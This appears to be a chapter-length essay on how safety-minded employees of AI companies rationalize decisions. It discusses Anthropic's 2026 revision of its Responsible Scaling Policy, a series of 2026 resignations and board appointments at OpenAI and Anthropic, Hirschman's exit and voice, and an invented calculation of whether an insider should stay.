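A standard can drift a long way if people compare each decision only with the previous one. In a hypothetical example, a company's first model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious accident, and each later release is 10% riskier than the last.

| Invented example | Accidents per 1,000 such releases | Compared with the previous release | Compared with the first release |
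|---|---|---|---|
| First release | 1.00 | – | – |
| After 1 step | 1.10 | 10% riskier | 1.1 times the risk |
| After 5 steps | 1.61 | 10% riskier | 1.6 times the risk |
| After 10 steps | 2.59 | 10% riskier | 2.6 times the risk |

After ten increases of 10% each, the risk per release is about 2.6 times the original. The chance of at least one accident across all eleven releases is about 1.8%, compared with 1.1% if the risk had stayed the same. Nobody approved a 2.6-fold increase in a single decision, and a reviewer who asked only whether each model was much worse than the last would never have found one that was.

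A fixed limit would catch the drift. If the company had ruled out anything more than 1.5 times as risky as the first model, it would have stopped at the fifth step. In practice nobody can measure the risk of an AI model to within 10%, so a company could drift without knowing it. It might also accept more risk deliberately because the benefits had grown, but then someone would have to argue for that openly.

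### Four arguments heard in AI companies

People who care about safety often give one of four reasons for going along with a decision that worries them. Any of these reasons can be true, but they all support doing what the company already wants, which is usually also good for the person's career.

| Argument | What would make it sound | Sign that it is an excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Someone worse would take my post | The likely replacement would make worse decisions, and this matters more than the help the insider gives the company | The insider can't name a decision that they changed |
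| A safe company must stay at the frontier | Its research and influence reduce risk by more than its competition adds | Nobody will say how large a lead, or how great a danger, would be enough to slow down |
| Rivals will release it anyway | A rival would release something as dangerous at about the same time, whatever the company did | The company uses the argument when it would be first, or when its own releases speed rivals up |
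| I must save my influence for a bigger fight | Objecting now would cost real influence, and a more important dispute is likely | The insider never says what the bigger fight would look like, and every dispute turns out to be too small |

The last argument leads to the effectiveness trap that James Thomson saw in Washington. The argument about rivals has a different weakness, because acting on it can help make it true. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, wanted to scale up language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately, to gain time to make them safe before others caught up. OpenAI began offering GPT-3 to customers in June 2020, and researchers at Google, DeepMind and Facebook then pressed for bigger models of their own. Amodei and several colleagues left to found Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic said in March 2023 that it did not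 wish to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and it now sells some of the most capable models in the world.

Some critics in the effective altruism community, which has supplied many AI safety researchers and donors, argue that Anthropic's founders were speeding up AI from the start while describing this as safety work. They concede that their case is not balanced. It leaves out good things the founders have done, skips many details, and can give the founders too much responsibility for GPT, which Ilya Sutskever, Alec Radford and others also drove. Hao's reporting also complicates the charge, because most companies committed fully to large language models only after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, long after Amodei had left OpenAI. ChatGPT built on his team's work, but nobody knows how much later something like it would have appeared without that work.

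### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The third version took effect on 24 February 2026. It dropped or weakened three commitments:

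- The general promise to pause is gone. Anthropic now promises to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over every competitor.
- Security strong enough to stop states from stealing its most dangerous models is now a recommendation for the whole industry, not something Anthropic promises to achieve alone.
- Anthropic no longer promises to make a documented case that it has reduced the risks once AI can do the work of an entry-level researcher. It recommends that the industry make a similar case at a much higher level, when AI could compress two years of progress into one.

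Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also added several things:

- The company must publish a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months, including models used only internally if they pose significant extra risks.
- It must publish a roadmap of safety goals, which are not binding, and grade its own progress.
- Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve a risk report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals being dangerous too.
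- An outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers extremely capable models and the public version omits important information.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Its old promise to pause had also always been conditional. Williams and Freund note that the 2023 version allowed for an "extreme emergency", and that from 2024 Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival was passing a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

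### The company's reasons and the critics' case

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous, because models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge but nobody could show that they were dangerous. Governments had become less interested in regulating AI. And some of the safeguards needed for more powerful models might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic argues in the policy that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. Futurism quotes Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, as telling TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, also citing TIME, Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously.

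Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, gives another reason for it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He writes that the old rules put staff under an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", since admitting that a model had them could have forced the company to stop. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he felt the pressure. On this account, a strict promise can itself cause rationalization by biasing the people who decide whether it applies.

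This is a good argument against letting a company judge its own thresholds, but a weaker one for dropping the pause, because Anthropic could have let an outsider decide whether a model had crossed one. Karnofsky replies that outside review is still experimental, and that few organisations have both the expertise and enough independence from Anthropic. He has a conflict of interest, since he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and has disclosed a financial interest in the company through her.

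Critics mainly complain that people had relied on the promise. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, collects examples. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, once told a sceptic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Critics argue that such assurances helped Anthropic recruit safety researchers and deflect criticism. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thinks people who break promises should be held accountable.

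Chris Painter of METR told TIME that without clear thresholds there could be a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows too slowly for any single moment to cause alarm. The standard in the invented example drifts in the same way. Anthropic's own list of changes partly supports this worry. In March 2025 the company dropped a promise to define the tests for each new level of danger in advance. In May, the month it first activated its stricter safeguards, it narrowed them so that they no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum from about that time, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, criticised the company.

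Later changes strengthened some commitments and weakened others, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* as of July 2026. The company added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in situations the policy doesn't cover, and let the Trust request outside reviews. But it stopped promising the full risk reports to every cleared employee, and now promises them to at least 200.

### Testing the arguments on the revision

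The claim that rivals will go ahead anyway shows one sign of being an excuse, because Anthropic changed its rules even though it wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Under the 2024 exception, a rival had to be passing the threshold before Anthropic could relax its safeguards. thezvi points out that Anthropic can now pass it first. But if Anthropic had waited, it would have been rewriting its rules with a finished model ready to launch, which would have looked worse and probably produced worse rules. Anthropic also held back Claude Mythos Preview two months after the change, so it does not treat competition as a reason to release everything.

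Under the new policy, Anthropic would slow down only if it had, or was about to have, an extremely capable model and also had clear evidence that no competitor would soon match it. Anthropic judges for itself whether these conditions are met, and Karnofsky concedes that it is very hard to know what competitors have. The policy will rarely restrain Anthropic, because the company can almost never show that the conditions are met.

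Karnofsky's case against an immediate pause resembles the argument about saving influence. He expects that pausing on today's evidence would look like crying wolf and encourage competitors. He also says that a pause could be right in the future and that he has written a private document on when it would be. Such a document is better than only a feeling that the time has not come, but outsiders can't check whether he follows it.

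The argument that someone worse would take the post applies here to the whole company. Anthropic says that if it fell behind, it would lose its ability to do safety research and to influence others. That argument is sound only if Anthropic uses its position for those purposes. Williams and Freund argued that a company that blames competition should push harder for regulation that binds everyone. Amodei has since called for a slowdown and proposed a federal law, and Anthropic has delayed part of the training of its next model by six weeks. These steps count in favour of the company's explanation. thezvi had promised to admit being wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost, and it is debatable whether this delay meets that condition.

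### Did Anthropic's staff sincerely change their minds?

The written record is fairly strong evidence that Karnofsky is sincere. In 2023, before he worked at Anthropic, he helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies, and METR's introduction to them already said that a careful company might have to keep going if others did. He began pushing for the revision in February 2025, a year before it took effect. But the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes an earlier essay in which he described companies promising to "delay AI deployment and/or development" if safeguards were not ready. He also expressed concern about less responsible companies in that essay, so it doesn't settle whether he was sincere.

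Employees who had described the pause as binding changed their position more. One of them, Drake Thomas, thinks the new policy is better but wrote of feeling "something like mourning or grief" for the original. He said that he and other employees had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were, and that this deserved criticism. People who rationalize tend to remember having held their new view all along, so his admission suggests that he sincerely changed his mind. Working at Anthropic could still have made the new arguments more persuasive to him, just as advisers in the experiment valued a company more highly when they worked for the seller.

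Mrinank Sharma reacted differently to the pressures of working at Anthropic. He led the safeguards research team, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation, Listened*, and left on 9 February, two weeks before the new policy. In his resignation letter, published as *Why I Left Anthropic*, he wrote that he had seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", in himself and in the organisation, where "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He also praised his colleagues' sincerity and willingness to make difficult decisions.

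The letter doesn't mention the policy, though critics can easily read it as a protest against the revision. Sharma may well have seen a draft, since Thomas says drafts had been widely visible inside the company for at least three months. Sharma also gave other reasons for leaving, including a wish to write and perhaps study poetry. He had described the pressures in more detail in two internal documents, which confidentiality agreements prevent him from sharing. The letter is therefore good evidence that a senior safety researcher felt pressure to compromise, but it doesn't indicate which decisions he had in mind.

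### Writing the reasons down beforehand

Medical research offers some evidence that writing plans down in advance limits self-serving judgement. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) looked at large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Before 2000, when researchers did not have to register their main outcome in advance, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards. Other things also changed, including the standard of ordinary care, but researchers who can choose their measure of success after seeing the results will often find one that shows a benefit.

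An insider could do something similar on their first day by writing down which decisions they would oppose, what evidence would change their mind, and who should judge whether that evidence has appeared. If they later support one of those decisions, a colleague can check the list. If the evidence they named has appeared, they have probably changed their mind because of it, but if the only new facts are a launch date and a competitor's announcement, they are more likely to be rationalizing. If the reason is one that nobody foresaw, the colleague can ask whether the insider would have accepted equally strong evidence for more caution.

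Karnofsky objects that commitments made in advance can be bad, and a company may then have to choose between following a foolish rule and breaking a promise. This is a serious problem for promises, but a written record of expectations doesn't have to bind anyone. Karnofsky could give a dated copy of his private document to METR or Anthropic's Trust and remain free to depart from it. If the circumstances he described arrived and Anthropic carried on, someone outside the company's management could ask him why.

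## Is it better to stay, to leave or to join?

Insiders can leave if they fear that the company is co-opting them or that they have begun to rationalize. More people may then hear their warning, but the company loses one of the people most likely to object. In autumn 2026, one well-known researcher left Anthropic, another chose to stay there, a third left OpenAI and a fourth joined OpenAI's nonprofit board. No public evidence yet shows that any of them changed a deployment.

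### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or object from within (voice). He had been puzzled that Nigeria's state railway stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to lorries, so the railway lost its loudest critics. Their departure didn't force the railway to improve either, because the government covered its losses.

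Exit can strengthen voice or weaken it. Managers listen more carefully to someone who might leave, but once the most worried people have gone, those who remain object less. This may have happened at OpenAI in 2024. Jan Leike left and, according to Fortune, wrote that he had been disagreeing with its leaders "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point". Others left within about three months, including co-founder John Schulman. He and Leike both joined Anthropic. Their moves may have made Anthropic's models safer, but left fewer people to argue for caution at OpenAI.

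Hirschman thought loyalty helped because it made people slower to leave, which gave voice more time to work. It stops helping when managers know that someone will never leave, because they can then safely ignore that person.

Hirschman also saw that leaving does less good when an organisation harms everybody. A passenger can stop using a bad railway, but a researcher who quits an AI company is still affected by its models. He thought this could justify staying in a government on a dangerous course, so that somebody sensible would be there in a crisis. But he recognised that timid officials could use the same argument as an excuse, and that it would become more convincing as the policy got worse.

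### Resigning in protest

In *Resignation in Protest* (1975), Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck found that fewer than one in ten senior US officials who resigned between 1900 and 1970 publicly objected to a policy when they left, and that those who did seldom held comparable office again. British ministers who resigned in protest fared better, because they kept their seats in Parliament and could keep arguing there. Anthony Eden, for example, resigned as foreign secretary in 1938 and later became prime minister.

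AI researchers are in some ways closer to the British ministers. They may give up valuable shares if they leave, but rivals, universities and nonprofits want to hire them. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, Brundage wrote that he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish. He has since founded an institute that promotes outside audits of AI companies.

AI researchers give up less by leaving, so more of them leave, and the public learns less from each departure. Gizmodo compared leading safety work at OpenAI to being the drummer in Spinal Tap, a fictional band that keeps losing its drummers.

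A resignation that fails to stop a decision can still lead to its reversal. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Archibald Cox, the prosecutor investigating Watergate. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and left. The next official in line, Robert Bork, dismissed Cox that evening, but public anger forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor within two weeks. Richardson and Ruckelshaus had refused one specific order that anybody could understand, and Congress and the courts had the power to respond. Both men later held high office again.

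Resignations from OpenAI have rarely had a clear result. The clearest concerned its treatment of departing staff, not its models. After Daniel Kokotajlo left, the company dropped its threat to take back shares from leavers who would not promise to stay silent. In March 2026 Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics work, resigned over an agreement with the Pentagon. She said that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". According to Michigan Public (2026), OpenAI defended the agreement and said it ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

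### Four choices in autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September he announced that he had left because neither company was acting responsibly and both were "gambling with our lives". Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development.

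Sanders had wanted AI regulation before Coxon resigned, and no pause had become law by early December. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for an industry slowdown that same month, but he had already argued in June that the government should be able to block dangerous models. Coxon clearly won attention, but it is hard to identify a decision he changed. Anthropic also lost a researcher who made its models more capable, though a company that size can probably replace him.

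Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, stayed and publicly agreed with him. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Hubinger's post, in which he put the risk of extinction above 10% but wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best". That trust in the company's intentions is the closest thing in the post to a reason for staying.

*An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that this endorsement from inside mattered more than the resignation. The endorsement probably made Coxon harder to dismiss as a disgruntled former employee, since Hubinger had a job to lose and could still see the company's evidence. But "trying its best" is also reassuring, especially from someone whose word on safety carries weight. Anthropic is not known to have punished Hubinger for the post. That may mean it welcomes criticism, or that Hubinger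 has become a critic whose dissent it tolerates but does not act on, as George Ball was on Vietnam.

David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years, during which he led the drafting of its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. In The Atlantic on 3 October, he wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", an approach he thought too dangerous for more capable models. According to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, he proposed running AI companies like nuclear plants or airlines, with layers of backup so that one human mistake can't cause a disaster. He also wanted a new science of alignment before anyone built much stronger models.

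Robinson blamed the company's culture and thought that particular rules and new laws would not be enough, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). His view deserves some weight because he wrote many of the rules himself. One of his examples is easy to check. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese account of his essay, reports that he said he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience in aviation safety, nuclear safety or financial risk control. The company could respond by hiring people with that experience. Culture in general is much harder to act on because executives have no single decision to reverse.

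Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports OpenAI's reply that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring. These measures can't easily be credited to Robinson. At a White House meeting a few days before his essay, AI executives had committed to bringing in outside analysts. OpenAI had also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra that week, just before he published. The cancellation was its most dramatic act of restraint, and it relied on the work of researchers who were still at the company.

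The reaction to the essay also shows how such warnings can lose their effect. J. Nathan Matias called Robinson one of the most pragmatic people he knew and wrote that his leaving should make people "notice and take action" (Matias (2026)). But many commenters on the forum Hacker News were tired of resignation letters, according to 爱范儿. Some wanted people who quit on principle to disclose how many shares they had sold, and others suspected a publicity stunt for OpenAI's planned share sale. Money may well explain when people feel free to speak, but it doesn't show that what they say is false. Disclosure would still be fair, since it would let readers judge the motive.

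Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021, announced on 9 September 2026 that he was joining its nonprofit board and its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He joined because he believed OpenAI could greatly reduce the risk if it responded well.

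He tried to limit the credibility he lent the company by writing that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices, and that outsiders should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Begeek's *Paul Christiano rejoint OpenAI en pleine crise sur la sécurité* (2026) still described the appointment, which came as critics attacked OpenAI's safety procedures, as a political signal. The disclaimer helps readers who see it, but many people will hear only that a famous critic has joined.

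Christiano's public warnings had not softened two months after he joined the board. Forbes Australia reported that in November he told an audience in Toronto there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". This is mild evidence that joining did not quickly co-opt him, though he could keep warning the public while losing every argument in the committee. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra 19 days after he joined, but there is no public evidence of whether he or the committee influenced the decision.

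| Person | Choice | Formal power over launches afterwards | What visibly followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | Left Anthropic | None | Huge attention and a senator's promise of a bill |
| Hubinger | Stayed at Anthropic | No known power to stop a launch | Support for Coxon's warning from inside |
| Robinson | Left OpenAI | None | Interviews, debate and a general reply from OpenAI |
| Christiano | Joined OpenAI's nonprofit board | A vote on a committee that can halt releases | Continued public warnings; his committee work is secret |

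These choices also supported each other. Hubinger backed up Coxon, and Robinson quoted Christiano's statement in his essay, so a reader could see that one of OpenAI's overseers took the danger seriously. People who stay or join can help others leave credibly, but only if they speak in public.

### The Axon resignations

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, is a better example of resignations accompanying a product change. It set up an ethics board of outside experts in 2018. The board could only make recommendations, but in 2019 Axon followed the board's advice to keep facial recognition off its body cameras.

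In spring 2022 Axon's AI ethics board voted 8 to 4 against even a small police trial of drones carrying Tasers. On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, chief executive Rick Smith announced a plan to put such drones in schools. The board objected publicly. Axon paused the project within days, as nine of the board's 12 members were resigning.

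It is hard to tell whether the resignations led to the pause, because the two came so close together and many other people had also attacked the plan. Still, the members had several advantages that Robinson lacked. They left as a group over a single product that any parent could picture and that Axon had not yet sold. Most of them also had careers elsewhere, so they lost little by leaving.

But they gave up their influence over everything else. In 2023 Axon bought Sky-Hero, which makes small drones for police and soldiers, and in late 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with facial recognition. Both might have happened even with the old board in place, but the people who had talked Axon out of facial recognition in 2019 were no longer there to try again.

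### Acting together

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI development. Signing together protects individuals, because OpenAI can dismiss three researchers much more easily than the nearly 400 of its employees who signed.

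The letter's effects are uncertain. Amodei called for a slowdown in September under a title that echoed the letter's, and Sam Altman backed him. But the Hugging Face break-in had become public shortly before the letter, and would have worried executives even without it. The government was less receptive to a slowdown. According to Axios, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause" because China would not.

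OpenAI's staff had much more effect in November 2023, when their threat to leave helped bring Altman back. Nearly the whole company joined in, the directors could grant the demand at once, and refusing would have wrecked the business. The July signers were a much smaller share of their companies' staff, made no threat and asked a government to act. Employees have shown they can force a decision within days, but they used that power to restore a chief executive and have never used it to stop a launch.

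Brookings' *Researchers United*, a 2025 commentary by a venture capitalist, argues that AI staff have unusual bargaining power because so few people can do their jobs. It cites an AI technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world once knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. It suggests staff could press for a seat on the board, or for a works council, a body through which employees advise management. It concedes that perhaps no employee can stop a release alone, and that others will replace those who quit.

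This power may not last, because the threat to resign will worry executives less as AI does more of the work. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", and Christiano thinks full automation of AI research could be several months to several years away. Staff who want a board seat or a right to delay launches would do better to ask while companies still need them.

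### Should safety-minded people work at AI companies at all?

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in *Ten people on the inside* (2025) that a handful of committed staff could help even at a careless company. He imagined a developer in a hurry that doesn't worry much about misaligned AI but employs about ten people who do. They can't make the company slow down or spend much, but they can add cheap safeguards that don't annoy their colleagues, such as monitoring AI agents, and gather evidence of bad behaviour that might later persuade others. Outside researchers can help by designing safeguards that such a small team could install.

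This modest plan is more believable because it doesn't require the ten to win an argument about a launch. But they depend on managers who tolerate them, and OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October. Their safeguards might also encourage the company to deploy models it would otherwise hold back. OpenAI, for example, relied partly on monitoring to justify releasing Astra. Shlegeris's argument is therefore strongest when the company would launch anyway, and weaker when better safeguards would persuade an undecided company to launch.

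Remmelt Ellen argues in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* that such work does more harm than good at the leading companies. He says safety researchers can't keep up with models that grow more complex each year, and their methods help turn models into products. Managers can also move them to other work, and long hours among well-paid colleagues may distort their judgement. Companies can cite their safety researchers when recruiting idealistic engineers, lobbying politicians or marketing to customers.

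Christiano's career is a good test of the claim about products. He helped develop training from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, as a way to make AI do what its users want. The technique later helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. Christiano argued in 2023 that the research had been worthwhile, partly because it had sped AI up only slightly and others would soon have done the same work. He may be right, but he was judging his own work, and nobody can observe how AI would have developed without it.

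80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, replied to Ellen that a job at one of these companies can be the best step for some people, even in roles outside safety. But in its guidance it urged "an enormous amount of care" before joining an organisation that might do great harm. Ellen objected that many readers of its job board would click through to apply without seeing that warning.

One commenter defended joining on the grounds that the company would otherwise hire somebody less skilled and less worried about safety, and would still advertise its concern almost as convincingly. The commenter added that an engineer who builds the models may see more than the safety staff do, and that colleagues may find an engineer's warnings harder to dismiss. Coxon fits that description, though he spoke to his largest audience after he left.

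Ellen answered that people should consider what they could achieve together that no single applicant could. If respected organisations stopped recommending these jobs, many people might see the companies differently. This is a fair reply for an organisation like 80,000 Hours, whose advice reaches thousands of people. It is less useful to an applicant deciding alone, because the company will fill the post whether or not a boycott starts.

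### Estimating one's own influence

Much of this disagreement depends on how likely a particular insider is to change a decision. In an invented example, a safety researcher expects one important launch decision in the next two years. Changing it would prevent 100 points of harm. By staying, she does 3 points of harm by lending the company legitimacy and 4 points by helping to build more dangerous models. All these figures measure the difference between her and whoever would replace her. The value of staying is:

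(her chance of changing the decision × 100) − 3 − 4

| Invented example: chance of changing the decision | Expected benefit | Legitimacy lent | Work advanced | Net value of staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | −3 | −4 | −5 |
| 5% | 5 | −3 | −4 | −2 |
| 7% | 7 | −3 | −4 | 0 |
| 10% | 10 | −3 | −4 | +3 |
| 20% | 20 | −3 | −4 | +13 |

She should stay only if her chance is above 7%. If she believes it is 20% when it is really 5%, she will think staying does 13 points of good when it actually does 2 points of harm. If a public resignation would itself do 3 points of good, the dividing line rises to 10%.

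All the numbers are uncertain, but her own influence is the one she is worst placed to judge. People tend to overrate their share of joint work. When Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly (1979) asked husbands and wives how much of various household tasks they each did, the two answers usually added up to more than 100%. Her salary, shares and friendships also give her reason to prefer a high estimate. The advisers in Moore and colleagues' experiments could not tell how far their role had shifted their judgement, and she probably can't either.

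Insiders can also underestimate their influence. An exhausted researcher may remember the launches she failed to stop and forget the designs that engineers quietly changed after talking to her. Once she has resigned, she has a motive to believe she never had any influence.

Insiders correct these errors slowly through experience. Suppose she has worked on 12 launches, as Robinson did, and changed none of them. If she had a 22% chance of changing each one, she would still have had about a 5% chance of that result (0.78^12). So her record can't comfortably rule out a 20% chance, which would make staying clearly worthwhile. To rule out even a 10% chance with the same confidence, she would need 29 launches without a success, and few people stay that long.

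She can make a better estimate by considering the job as well as herself. If nobody in her job has ever delayed a launch, and the rules give her no power to do so, she would need a specific reason to expect to be the first. A colleague with nothing to gain from her decision could make a separate estimate before hearing hers. If the colleague's estimate is 3% and hers is 20%, she should at least find out why they differ before she accepts another year of shares.
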